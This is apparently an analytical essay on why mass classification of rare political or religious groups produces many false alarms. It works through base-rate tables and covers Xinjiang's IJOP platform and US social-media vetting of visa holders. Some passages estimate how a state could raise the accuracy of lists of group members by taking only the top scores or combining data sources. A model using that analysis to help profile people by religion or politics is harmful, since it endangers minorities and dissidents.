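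For half of all flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio has to be 99. With an AUC of 0.91, a program can reach this ratio with a very strict cut-off, but it then finds only about 13,500 of the 100,000 members. With an AUC of 0.72, the cut-off would have to be so high that the program would probably flag nobody. Pollanen estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a tool whose assessments of defendants have influenced whom American courts jail, so the weaker classifier is about as informative as COMPAS.

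### The base rate and the cut-off

The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and changes only the share of people who belong to the movement.

| Base rate | Precision, AUC 0.72 | Precision, AUC 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% | 57% |
| 30% | 64% | 84% |

The weak classifier has a higher precision when a movement makes up 10% of the population than the strong one has when it makes up 1%. The National Research Council found the same pattern for lie detectors with an AUC of 0.90. If half of the people tested were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off. If ten of 10,000 employees tested were spies, only 0.5% to 5% of those who failed would be spies.

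Officials can move the cut-off, but they can't change the base rate. The following figures are for a base rate of 1%, with precision in brackets.

| False alarm rate | Members found, AUC 0.72 | Members found, AUC 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49,300 (2%) | 85,400 (4%) |
| 5% | 20,600 (4%) | 59,900 (11%) |
| 1% | 6,700 (6%) | 33,400 (25%) |
| 0.1% | 1,200 (11%) | 11,600 (54%) |

To find 80% of the members, a state would have to flag about 1.4 million other people with the strong classifier and 5 million, half the population, with the weak one. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores to represent realistic probabilities keeps everyone in the same order, so it would not improve the available trade-offs.

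### Taking only the top of the list

Officials can also rank everyone and select those with the highest scores, instead of choosing a false alarm rate. Wang and Kosinski illustrated this in 2018 with 1,000 men from their data, 70 of them gay to match their estimate of the share of gay men in the population. The last column below shows the bell-curve model's predictions for the same AUC of 0.91.

| Men taken from the top | Gay men among them | Predicted by the model |
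|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 23 | 22 |
| 100 | 47 | 44 |

The agreement suggests that the model is good enough for rough calculations. The same classifier can be 90% right or mostly wrong, depending on the length of the list. Nine of the ten men on the ten-man list are gay, but the list misses 61 of the 70 gay men.

For the movement of 100,000 in a population of 10 million, the model gives these results:

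| People taken from the top | Members among them, AUC 0.72 | Members among them, AUC 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 165 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 6,600 |
| 100,000 | 6,400 | 29,000 |

So a state with a strong classifier could compile a short and fairly accurate list of members of a rare group. The top row is the least certain, because it depends on the far ends of the two curves, where real scores are least likely to follow the model. It is also sensitive to the AUC, and at 0.80, which Dawei Wang obtained for men with five pictures each, only about 400 of the top 1,000 would be members. The people at the very top are probably those who signal their membership most openly, some of whom the police will already know.

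### What lowers accuracy outside the laboratory

A real population includes people in the middle whom researchers often leave out, as Kosinski did with centrists. For a movement, these are sympathisers, former members and relatives, who may read the same pages and use the same words as members. They count as non-members but get higher scores than most other non-members.

People and platforms also change. If a slogan spreads beyond the movement, or a new phone camera alters everyone's pictures, a cut-off that used to flag 5% of non-members may flag more. Members may also hide their affiliation, especially if it could send them to prison. The National Research Council points out that the incentive to beat a test grows with the stakes.

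The table shows how much such changes could matter for the strong classifier if officials kept the original cut-off. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Members found | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59,900 | 495,000 | 11% |
| One non-member in ten is a sympathiser who scores halfway between the groups | 59,900 | 686,000 | 8% |
| Everyone's score rises by 0.2 standard deviations | 67,400 | 735,000 | 8% |
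| Half the members hide well enough to score like non-members | 32,500 | 495,000 | 6% |
| All three | 37,400 | 968,000 | 4% |

With all three changes, the strong classifier's precision is about the same as the weak one's in the original example.

Noisy labels are harder to put in such a table because they can make a program seem less or more accurate than it is. Random mistakes lower its measured accuracy, since some correct answers are counted as wrong. But if police records wrongly list many bearded men as members, a program that learns to flag beards will score well when officials test it on the same records. The problem is worse for rare groups. If a movement has 100,000 members in a population of 10 million, and the records are wrong about just 1% of members and 1% of non-members, they will list 99,000 members and 99,000 non-members as belonging to it.

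Uneven surveillance has a similar effect. Pollanen imagines two groups with the same rate of violent crime, one of which the police watch more closely. Among people who would not offend, each of ten recorded "risk factors" appears in 15% of the less-watched group and 35% of the other. The same cut-off then produces a false alarm rate of 1.1% in the less-watched group and 14.8% in the other, with precision of 64% and 11% respectively. Pollanen assumes that offenders in the two groups have equally long records, which may not be true. Still, a religious minority whose mosques have cameras outside could easily end up with more false alarms per person than the majority.

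### What raises it

Several sources of information are better than one. If two sources are independent and each follows the bell-curve model, their distances combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

d = √(d₁² + d₂²).

If predictions from faces (AUC 0.72) and Facebook likes (AUC 0.85) were independent, combining them would give an AUC of 0.88. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the combination would find 51,500 members, compared with 42,900 for likes alone. Five independent sources as weak as faces would give an AUC of about 0.90. The actual gain would be smaller because real sources overlap. For example, a face and a list of likes both reveal age and gender. Kosinski expects that using several pictures per person, or including the hair, clothing and background that he cropped out, would also help.

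More text per person helps too, but it also raises the chance that a non-member has written something misleading. Suppose one in 50 of a member's texts suggests membership, one in 5,000 of a non-member's texts does the same, and the program flags anyone with at least one such text. With 21 texts per person, it finds 34,600 members and flags 41,500 others. With 200 texts per person, it finds 98,200 members, nearly all of them, but also flags 388,000 others, so the share of flagged people who are members falls from 45% to 20%.

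*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues that as data accumulate in large databases, alerts can lose their value as evidence even when each coincidence is extremely rare. Requiring two incriminating texts instead of one would reduce the 388,000 to about 7,700 if the program's mistakes were independent, but they won't be. A journalist who covers the movement, for example, may write dozens of texts that look incriminating.

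Inference is unnecessary when people state their affiliation publicly. If 30% of members do so, and one non-member in 10,000 appears to because of a joke or a shared name, a simple search finds 30,000 members and 990 others. Its precision is 97%, far higher than either classifier achieves with a list of that length. A seized membership roll would be more accurate still, and states that can get such records have little reason to infer affiliation from people's faces.

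### Does inaccuracy protect people?

One could conclude from these figures that mass screening for a small group is too inaccurate to be worth doing, and that this protects the group's members. The psychologist Floyd Rudmin made a similar argument about terrorists in *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation* (2006), soon after Americans learned that the National Security Agency was monitoring their communications. He assumed that 1,000 of 300 million Americans were terrorists, and that the agency would identify 40% of them while misidentifying 0.01% of everyone else. Only 1.3% of the people it identified would then be terrorists. Schneier reprinted the calculation in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) and agreed that the system was useless for finding terrorists.

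The number of false alarms depends on error rates that nobody outside the agency knew. Rudmin's assumptions imply about 75 false alarms per terrorist, while Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a calculation by Schneier that implies tens of millions.

Neither writer thought the argument protected political opponents. Rudmin pointed to a poll in which 30% of voters wanted to impeach President Bush. If surveillance could identify 90% of them and misidentified 1% of the rest, about 97% of its identifications would be correct (Rudmin gives 98%). Those error rates are much lower than those of the classifiers in the example, but even the weak classifier has a precision of 64% at that base rate. Any protection that low precision offers is therefore greatest for small groups.

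Readers of Schneier's blog objected that the flags could be a first filter for deciding whom to investigate. On Rudmin's figures, investigators would have to examine about 76 people to find one terrorist, instead of 300,000. The gain in the movement example is smaller but still useful. Police would have to check 100 people picked at random to find one member, compared with 25 from the weak classifier's list or nine from the strong classifier's list.

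Suppose the police then search the phones of everyone the weak classifier flagged, and the search catches 90% of the members and wrongly implicates 2% of the others. They identify 18,500 members and 9,900 non-members, a precision of 65%. The two steps together miss more than four-fifths of the movement, and the police have searched the phones of 495,000 non-members.

Whether a state can check everyone it flags depends on its manpower. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, argues that 9,999 false alarms in a city of a million would overwhelm investigators. But 2,000 officers who each checked one person per working day could get through all 515,600 flagged people in about a year. This would be quite feasible for a police state, though expensive for a democracy. The state also needs its officers to do the work. According to the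 Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University, the sociologist Han Zhang argues that local agents in dictatorships have often shirked such tasks, and that China has responded by monitoring the agents too.

Democracies also accept many false alarms. The European Union screens airline passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime, and officials check each hit before passing it on. Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, report that even 99.9% accuracy would mean 500,000 false alarms a year. Yet the 1,550 adults they surveyed in Finland accepted, on average, a false alarm rate of 14.7% for air travel, nearly three times the rate in the movement example. The researchers suggest that this may be because Finns have high trust in the authorities, or because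 respondents didn't consider harm to other people.

A repressive state may not bother to check whether the people it punishes are really enemies. According to the abstract of *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011), a rational dictator with poor information about enemies will knowingly imprison and kill people who are not enemies. The paper tests this idea against records from Stalin's archives. An earlier version, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), describes how Moscow set numerical targets for each region. In July 1937, Moscow assigned Western Siberia 5,000 victims in the most severely punished category and 12,000 in the next. Official statistics for 1930–32 and 1937–38 record about 1.6 million people executed or sent to camps for political offences, equal to 1.5% of Soviet adults.

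If the state in the example filled a quota of 1.5% from the top of the weak classifier's list, it would seize 150,000 people, of whom about 8,600 would be members. More than 90% of the movement would remain free, and 141,400 people would be punished for belonging to a movement they had not joined. The state might not realise how often the classifier was wrong. If it believed that 10% of the population belonged to the movement, it would expect 31% of the weak classifier's flags at the original cut-off to be correct, when the true figure was 4%.

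Better information would not necessarily make the state less repressive. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that dictators who know who their opponents are can repress them individually and spend less on buying the loyalty of the whole population. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strong classifier flags as many bystanders as the weak one but finds 59,900 members instead of 20,600. At a rate of 1%, it would flag only 99,000 bystanders and still find 33,400 members.

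False alarms could plausibly help a regime by frightening people out of criticizing it in public, since anyone might be next. They are less effective at discouraging people from joining or staying in a movement, because that depends on members facing a greater risk than others. In the example, a non-member has a 5% chance of being flagged, while a member's chance is 21% with the weak classifier and 60% with the strong one. If the program flagged people at random, both would face the same 5% chance, so leaving the movement would not make anyone safer.

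There is little evidence on how people respond to such odds. The National Research Council thought that lie detector tests probably deterred some spies, but found strikingly little research on deterrence. Nandong's theoretical study *State surveillance and collective dissent* concludes, according to its abstract, that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also stimulate dissent by giving citizens a chance to coordinate.

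## Screening of Uyghurs in Xinjiang

A state with enough officials can check huge numbers of people, even if most have done nothing wrong, and China has done this in Xinjiang. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region, which is in China's far northwest. Police there use a computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to pick out people for officials to investigate, and officials have sent many of those people to "political education" camps. Estimates from 2019 put the camps' population at up to one million.

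Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the app that connects officials to the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Without a password, they could study the app's forms and code but not its data on real people. They learned little about how the central system decides whom to flag.

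### Data and suspicious behaviour

The app prompts officials to record a person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account, religious and political status, and relatives. Officials are also prompted to record whether the person uses any of 51 internet tools that the authorities consider suspicious, such as WhatsApp. The platform links all this to the person's national identity number. It also tracks the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and uses data from electricity meters, petrol stations, parcel deliveries, cameras and checkpoints. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, not only Muslims.

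One menu in the app lists 36 "person types" that deserve special attention. Five of them are directly about religion:

- unofficial imams
- people who went on the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission
- people who shared or received "Wahhabism", an ultra-conservative form of Islam
- followers of certain religious scholars and intellectuals
- people who collected money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm"

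Most of the others have no obvious connection with religion. They include people who have given up their smartphones, people whose households use an abnormal amount of electricity, and people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door.

When the platform flags someone, it sends an official a "mission". If a household has used too much electricity, for example, the official sees the meter reading and the dates, visits the home and picks an explanation from a menu. The options include new appliances, renovation, being a farmer and "no explanation". The official then decides whether the police should investigate further.

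At checkpoints, the platform can recognise people by their faces, identity cards or phones. The app's code gives officers three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Family ties can also trigger a mission, for instance when a relative gets a new phone number.

A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu described her husband's case. Police found WhatsApp on his phone, and he told them that phones in the country where he lived came with it installed. They asked for a receipt, which she sent. Soon afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

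### Rules, machine learning and informants

Many accounts describe the whole system as AI. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) wrote in 2019 that the platform uses artificial intelligence to draw up lists of suspects. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese classified documents, told the ICIJ that the platform replaces human judgement with AI.

Human Rights Watch found from the app that much of the platform appeared to follow simple, fixed "if a, then b" rules. Under one such rule, officials are supposed to investigate if the person driving a car is not its registered owner. Unlike a classifier, a rule like this is not learned from labelled examples, and nobody has to test it before using it.

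Other alerts come from matching people against a list. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes a case in which a camera read a Uyghur driver's number plate and the platform matched it to his identity number. The platform then sent the nearest police station an alert to arrest him immediately because he had links abroad. Reading the plate required image recognition, but the police could have marked him for arrest without machine learning.

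Residents and officials supply much of the information. According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Identifying Religious Extremism*, an archive entry at the University of British Columbia, the authorities published 75 signs of possible religious extremism in 2017 and encouraged residents to report them. Since 2014 they have also sent some 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households. An informant or official has to judge how enthusiastically someone collects money for a mosque, because no sensor can detect this.

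It is unclear whether machine learning also predicts who is disloyal. Researchers linked to the police and to CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the platform, published an article on using electricity consumption to predict how much of a political threat someone poses, so the police were at least interested in such predictions. But Yang (2019), in *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs*, reported that AI helped feed data into the platform, for instance through facial recognition cameras, and that there was no evidence yet of it doing more. Fixed rules, lists and human reports can explain nearly all the documented cases from the years up to 2019.

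### The Aksu list

Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet, "List of IJOP Trainees". The list names more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, and usually gives the reason for each detention in a sentence or two. Radio Free Asia obtained the list from an anonymous source. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 immediate relatives on it, and two experts on Xinjiang judged it authentic.

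Many of the reasons for being on the list were religious, such as studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil or having a long beard. Others involved phone use or travel, including using Skype, repeatedly switching off a phone, or visiting Turkey. Some people were listed because they were "generally untrustworthy" or born after the 1980s.

Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained a woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number. Her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called that number.

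Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of planning, supporting or committing violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because officials had detained a relative for terrorism or extremism, or because a relative had downloaded or shared "extremist" material.

The recorded reason for an arrest may not always have been the real one. An official told Human Rights Watch that each area had an arrest quota, so officers picked up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. Later, officials grew tired of the work and checked alerts carelessly. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, recorded that everything was fine. Such records would be poor labels for training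 a classifier.

### One week in June 2017

The only detailed figures on what happened to flagged people come from *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, a secret police briefing that ICIJ published in 2019. It covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What happened | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
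| Could not be detained for now | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Unaccounted for | 419 | 2% |
| **All flagged** | **24,412** | **100%** |

These figures show that a flag often led to detention, but they do not show how accurate the flags were, because no one independently established which of the 24,412 people flagged were extremists, or even what would count as one. The platform's precision would be 67% if every detention counted as a correct flag, and 3% if only criminal detentions did.

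The briefing instructed officials to choose between detention, "education" and other measures according to the tags the platform had attached to each person, so their decisions were not an independent check on the platform either. The tags had "weights", which suggests some kind of scoring, but it is unclear from the briefing whether officials chose the weights or a program learned them.

Some of the 5,508 people whom officials could not detain had moved away, and others had died while someone else kept using their documents, so people who were not detained had not necessarily been cleared of suspicion. The briefing also described public officials and university students as "difficult to handle".

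Detention rates varied widely between prefectures. In Hotan, officials sent to camps or criminally detained about 92% of the people the platform had flagged, compared with about 32% in Kizilsu. The prefecture figures contain errors (the numbers flagged add up to 200 too many), but these are too small to explain the gap. Local officials' zeal and the space in the camps may have affected detention rates as much as the platform's findings did.

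The briefing also leaves out how many people the platform had screened and how many "extremists" it had missed, so the platform's false alarm rate and recall are unknown. If the aim was to find people planning violence, nearly all the flags were probably wrong, simply because such people are so rare.

### Cameras that recognise Uyghurs

Face analysis can label a passer-by as Uyghur without establishing who they are. Chinese researchers have published work on this. *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, a 2018 paper by Cunrui Wang and colleagues, describes algorithms trained to distinguish Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces.

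Companies have tested similar software for surveillance cameras. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential report on a test of facial recognition software from the Chinese company Megvii, running on Huawei's equipment. IPVM, which researches the video surveillance industry, found the report on Huawei's European website. The report, dated January 2018, lists "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and records that this function passed. According to The Washington Post (2020), which received the document from IPVM, the system could estimate the age, sex and ethnicity of each person in a crowd and alert the authorities when it detected a Uyghur.

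The published parts of the report give no error rates, so the result "passed" is weak evidence of accuracy. In most of China, fewer than one person in 100 is Uyghur, so false alerts could easily outnumber correct ones. In southern Xinjiang, where Uyghurs are the majority, most alerts would be correct but would do little to narrow a search.

Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" and that nobody had used the software in the real world. It deleted the document and later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. The function's name, "Uyghur alert", appears to conflict with these statements.

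Other companies went beyond testing. IPVM reported that China's three largest camera makers, Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, offered software to detect Uyghurs, and found about a dozen Chinese police departments using such software. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) disputed Hikvision's claims that it no longer offered the software.

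Chinese identity cards list the holder's ethnicity, so the police can tell whether someone at a checkpoint is Uyghur without this software. It is more useful for picking out Uyghurs in a crowd, especially in cities where few Uyghurs live.

### From ethnicity to disloyalty

A camera that detects Uyghurs classifies people by ethnicity, not belief. Uyghur ethnicity, like a Muslim name in India, usually indicates a Muslim family background, but not whether someone prays.

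The authorities treat ordinary religious practice as a sign of extremism. In one case ICIJ describes, a court sentenced a Uyghur man to ten years in prison after co-workers testified that he had urged them to pray, to avoid pornography and not to mix with people who did not pray. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018) says the campaign targeted anyone suspected of political disloyalty, which in Xinjiang "could mean any Uyghur".

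The Aksu list suggests that ethnicity mattered even though most of the app's rules do not mention it. About 20% of people in that part of Aksu are not Uyghur, so a list of 2,000 residents chosen regardless of ethnicity would include about 400 non-Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur. Few Han Chinese people, the country's majority, study the Quran, but many presumably travel to other cities or use a phone registered to someone else. Either the platform seldom flagged them for this or officials seldom detained those it flagged, but the list does not show which.

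### The government's justification

Chinese officials say they are fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism, and the violence they cite was real. Riots in the regional capital in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities from 2013 onwards. In 2019 the Chinese embassy in London told ICIJ's partner the Guardian that the leaked documents were "pure fabrication". It said that the camps were vocational training centres and had nothing to do with eradicating religious groups, and that Xinjiang had seen no terrorist incident in three years.

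The absence of attacks, if real, would not show that the platform had identified the right people. Locking up hundreds of thousands of people might prevent some attacks even if officials had chosen them at random. The government's own figures also make it hard to believe its claim that its systems target criminals "with precision". In March 2019 it said that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. In the week covered by the leaked briefing, officials in four prefectures sent more people than that to camps.

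### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

C4ADS, an American research organisation, reports in *Hardwired Repression* (2026) that the platform is still in operation and that signs of ethnic identity can trigger it. C4ADS also found plans for the region's data centres that included American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025.

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026) examined procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police were still acquiring AI-enabled biometric tools and that Hikvision and Uniview remained major suppliers. Such records are good evidence of what the police wanted, but not of how well the tools work or whom the police detain using them. No count of flagged people as detailed as the one from June 2017 seems to have become public since.

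The central government is now promoting AI in policing nationwide. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, call this a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy that leaders in Beijing struggle to oversee. The approach showed its limits in Xinjiang, where the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, but some still filled in its forms without doing the checks.

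The state may also be treating more kinds of behaviour as disloyal. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" such unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) predict that the state will use AI surveillance to enforce the law. Chinese surveillance work may also use foreign software. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), the American company Anthropic disclosed in September that it had disrupted a suspected state-linked intelligence operation that misused its Claude models.

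## Monitoring of political views in the United States

Since early 2025 the American government has searched the social media of foreign students, workers and immigrants for political views it considers hostile, and has revoked visas over what people posted. Its military and immigration agencies also buy location and browsing records that can reveal someone's religion or politics. Officials say AI helps with the social media reviews. As in Xinjiang, though, lists of names, human readers and people's own public statements can explain most documented cases.

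### Catch and Revoke

Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (March 2025) revealed "Catch and Revoke", an initiative that senior State Department officials said would cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. It would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts, mainly for signs of sympathy with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Officials had also checked the records of 100,000 students for arrests and suspensions rather than opinions.

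Most of the public evidence about how the reviews work comes from State Department cables and from officials' testimony at a trial in July 2025. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes both at length. The UAW, a car workers' union that also has about 120,000 members in higher education, is suing the government with two other unions. Their complaint is one side's account, but the cables are good evidence of what officials were ordered to do.

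The Department of Homeland Security set up a "Tiger Team" of intelligence analysts. Their superiors gave them the names of thousands of people, and the analysts read what these people had said online and wrote reports on them. A senior official from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) testified that a report might include phrases such as "Free Palestine". The department sent some reports to the State Department, which could revoke the person's visa. Secretary of State Marco Rubio could also declare that the person's presence harmed foreign policy, which makes even a permanent resident deportable. ICE could then arrest the person.

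The report on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and agents arrested him outside his home.

The trial revealed that officials had relied on tips from two pro-Israel groups, Canary Mission and Betar U.S., to build reports on protesters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*. Such tips can supply names without a classifier.

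The checks have since spread far beyond protesters:

| Date | People covered |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Some applicants for student and exchange visas, including anyone who held one in the US between October 2023 and August 2024 |
| May 2025 | Visa applicants travelling to Harvard University |
| June 2025 | All applicants for student and exchange visas |
| August 2025 | All 55 million visa holders, under "continuous vetting" |
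| December 2025 | Applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas and their families |

US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on green cards and citizenship, reported 12,502 individual checks for "anti-American" views in the 2025 fiscal year. Under a plan approved in February 2026, it will ask about 3.5 million people a year to list every social media account they have used in the past five years. The 2025 checks equal about one for every 277 of those people, few enough that human readers could do them.

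Reading the posts of 55 million visa holders, at ten minutes per person, would keep about 4,600 officials busy for a year. The government must therefore either automate much of this vetting or examine only a small share of visa holders closely.

### What counts against someone

The cables tell consular officers to look for sympathy with terrorist groups and for a "hostile attitude" towards American culture, government or founding principles. The June 2025 cable also encourages officers to consider refusing applicants who show signs of "political activism", even if nothing else in the law bars them.

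Officers must also consider whether an applicant's private account, or lack of any online presence, suggests evasiveness. A police app in Xinjiang similarly flagged people as suspicious if they stopped using a smartphone.

John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, testified that denouncing Zionism, calling Israel an "apartheid state" and calling for limits on American military aid to Israel could count as support for terrorism. Under guidance from March 2026, the officers who decide on green cards are to treat a history of supporting "anti-American" views as "overwhelmingly negative". One example of a damaging post is a map with "Israel" crossed out and "Palestine" written in. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments on the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

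These instructions don't make clear what should be flagged. Someone who celebrates a massacre and someone who wants to cut military aid might both count as supporters of terrorism. Armstrong could not remember "a concrete piece of guidance" on what counts as antisemitism. Two officers could read the same post and disagree, so their decisions would be unreliable labels for a classifier.

### The tools and their accuracy

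Several documents show that the agencies have, or want, automated tools. According to an ICE purchasing document cited in the UAW complaint, software from Penlink finds patterns and links that manual searches could not feasibly find. The complaint also cites reporting that the Department of Homeland Security uses a tool to detect "sentiment and emotion" and has used tools to search the social media histories of 1.5 million foreign students. In April 2025 the data company Palantir won a $30 million contract to build a platform called ImmigrationOS for ICE, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

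It is not publicly known whether any of these tools assigns people a political label or only finds posts for an analyst to read. Rubio declined to say how officials identify people "because obviously we're looking for more people".

In 2025 ICE also sought contractors who could use AI to classify social media posts as positive, neutral or negative, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). This technique, called sentiment analysis, is a poor way to measure political views. Two people may write equally furious posts about an immigration raid, one angry at the agents and the other at the protesters who blocked the agents' van. Counting positive and negative words cannot show which side each person is on, because that depends on what they are angry about.

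No agency appears to have published an accuracy figure for political views inferred from social media, or a count of people it flagged by mistake. Even an accurate program would wrongly flag many people at this scale. Suppose one in 200 of the 1.5 million students had endorsed a terrorist attack, and a program flagged 90% of them and 2% of the others. It would flag 6,750 students correctly and 29,850 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

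Under the June 2025 cable, officers must examine an applicant's "entire online presence", which makes such mistakes more likely because one old joke or clumsy sentence may look incriminating.

Human review corrects such errors only if officials act on their doubts. In two cases where no program had misread the person, the government tried to deport students despite problems its officials had foreseen. Before the State Department revoked Rümeysa Öztürk's visa, one of its deputy assistant secretaries worried that there was no evidence of antisemitism or of support for a terrorist organisation. Armstrong warned that Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident studying at Columbia University, might challenge his treatment in court as punishment for protected speech.

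### Security and free speech

The government justifies the monitoring by citing public safety and its wide powers over who may enter the country. A senior official told Axios that it would be "negligent" to ignore publicly available information about applicants, and that AI is one more resource for examining it. A 1952 law lets the secretary of state revoke the visas of foreigners he considers a threat. Rubio has said he is removing people who vandalise universities, harass students and take over buildings.

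This argument is strongest for people who openly praise a terrorist attack. A consular officer can reasonably consider that, and an open declaration is much better evidence than anything a classifier infers. The argument is far weaker for "political activism" or criticism of a foreign government, which the same instructions cover.

Abed Ayoub of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee objected that officials were "policing speech and using faulty technology". He compared the initiative to Operation Boulder, under which the Nixon administration spied on pro-Palestinian groups in 1972. The unions say that members have deleted accounts, stayed away from protests and given up leadership positions, and that some citizens have stopped posting online to protect foreign relatives. These accounts are plausible, but they come from plaintiffs who must show harm, and they do not establish how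 common such behaviour is.

This kind of monitoring has targeted both sides of politics. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the US Postal Service used AI tools in 2021 to follow right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed protests against lockdowns.

### The courts

Federal judges have mostly ruled against the government. On 30 September 2025, after a two-week trial, Judge William Young held that officials had violated the First Amendment by pursuing a policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian protest. In January 2026 he set the policy aside. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* quotes his finding that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had acted "intentionally and in concert".

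According to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, an appeals court has suspended the part of the order that would have let members of two academic associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The government filed a further brief on 29 October, which the institute published as *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), and the appeal now awaits argument.

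Young found that officials had targeted a handful of people for speaking out, in order to discourage others, but he did not find a plan to deport everyone with pro-Palestinian views. Targeting a few people can discourage others even without an accurate classifier, as long as they believe that someone may be reading their posts.

Three more rulings followed in 2026:

- In July a judge in Washington blocked a policy of denying visas to people who work on content moderation and misinformation. EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* explains that the policy appeared to single out those who favour more moderation.
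- In August Judge Noël Wise ruled that policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional, as reported by Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*.
- On 1 October Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' lawsuit, a decision that EFF (2026), a digital rights group, called a victory. He has not yet decided whether the surveillance is lawful.

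On 4 December, the Board of Immigration Appeals, a body within the Justice Department, ordered Mohsen Mahdawi's removal. According to the ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026), the board accepted that Mahdawi has First Amendment rights as a permanent resident, but held that deporting him for lawful speech does not violate them.

All of these disputes concern whether the government may punish people for their views, not whether it identifies those views correctly. If Young is right, the policy would be unlawful even if every report on a student were accurate.

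### Buying records instead of demanding them

The social media reviews mostly concern foreigners, but commercially available information covers citizens too. It includes records that app developers and other companies sell to data brokers, showing where phones have been, which websites people have visited and what they have bought.

The purchase most directly connected with religion came to light in 2020. The news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The purchase also covered other apps, with millions of American users. The Defense Department admits that it buys commercial data but has given only very general reasons. It is not known whether the command used the data to identify Muslims or took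 whatever the seller's apps had collected.

Identifying Muslims this way would hardly require machine learning. Most people who install an app for Muslim prayer times are presumably Muslim, so a list of its users would have high precision. Its recall would be lower, since many Muslims use a different app or none.

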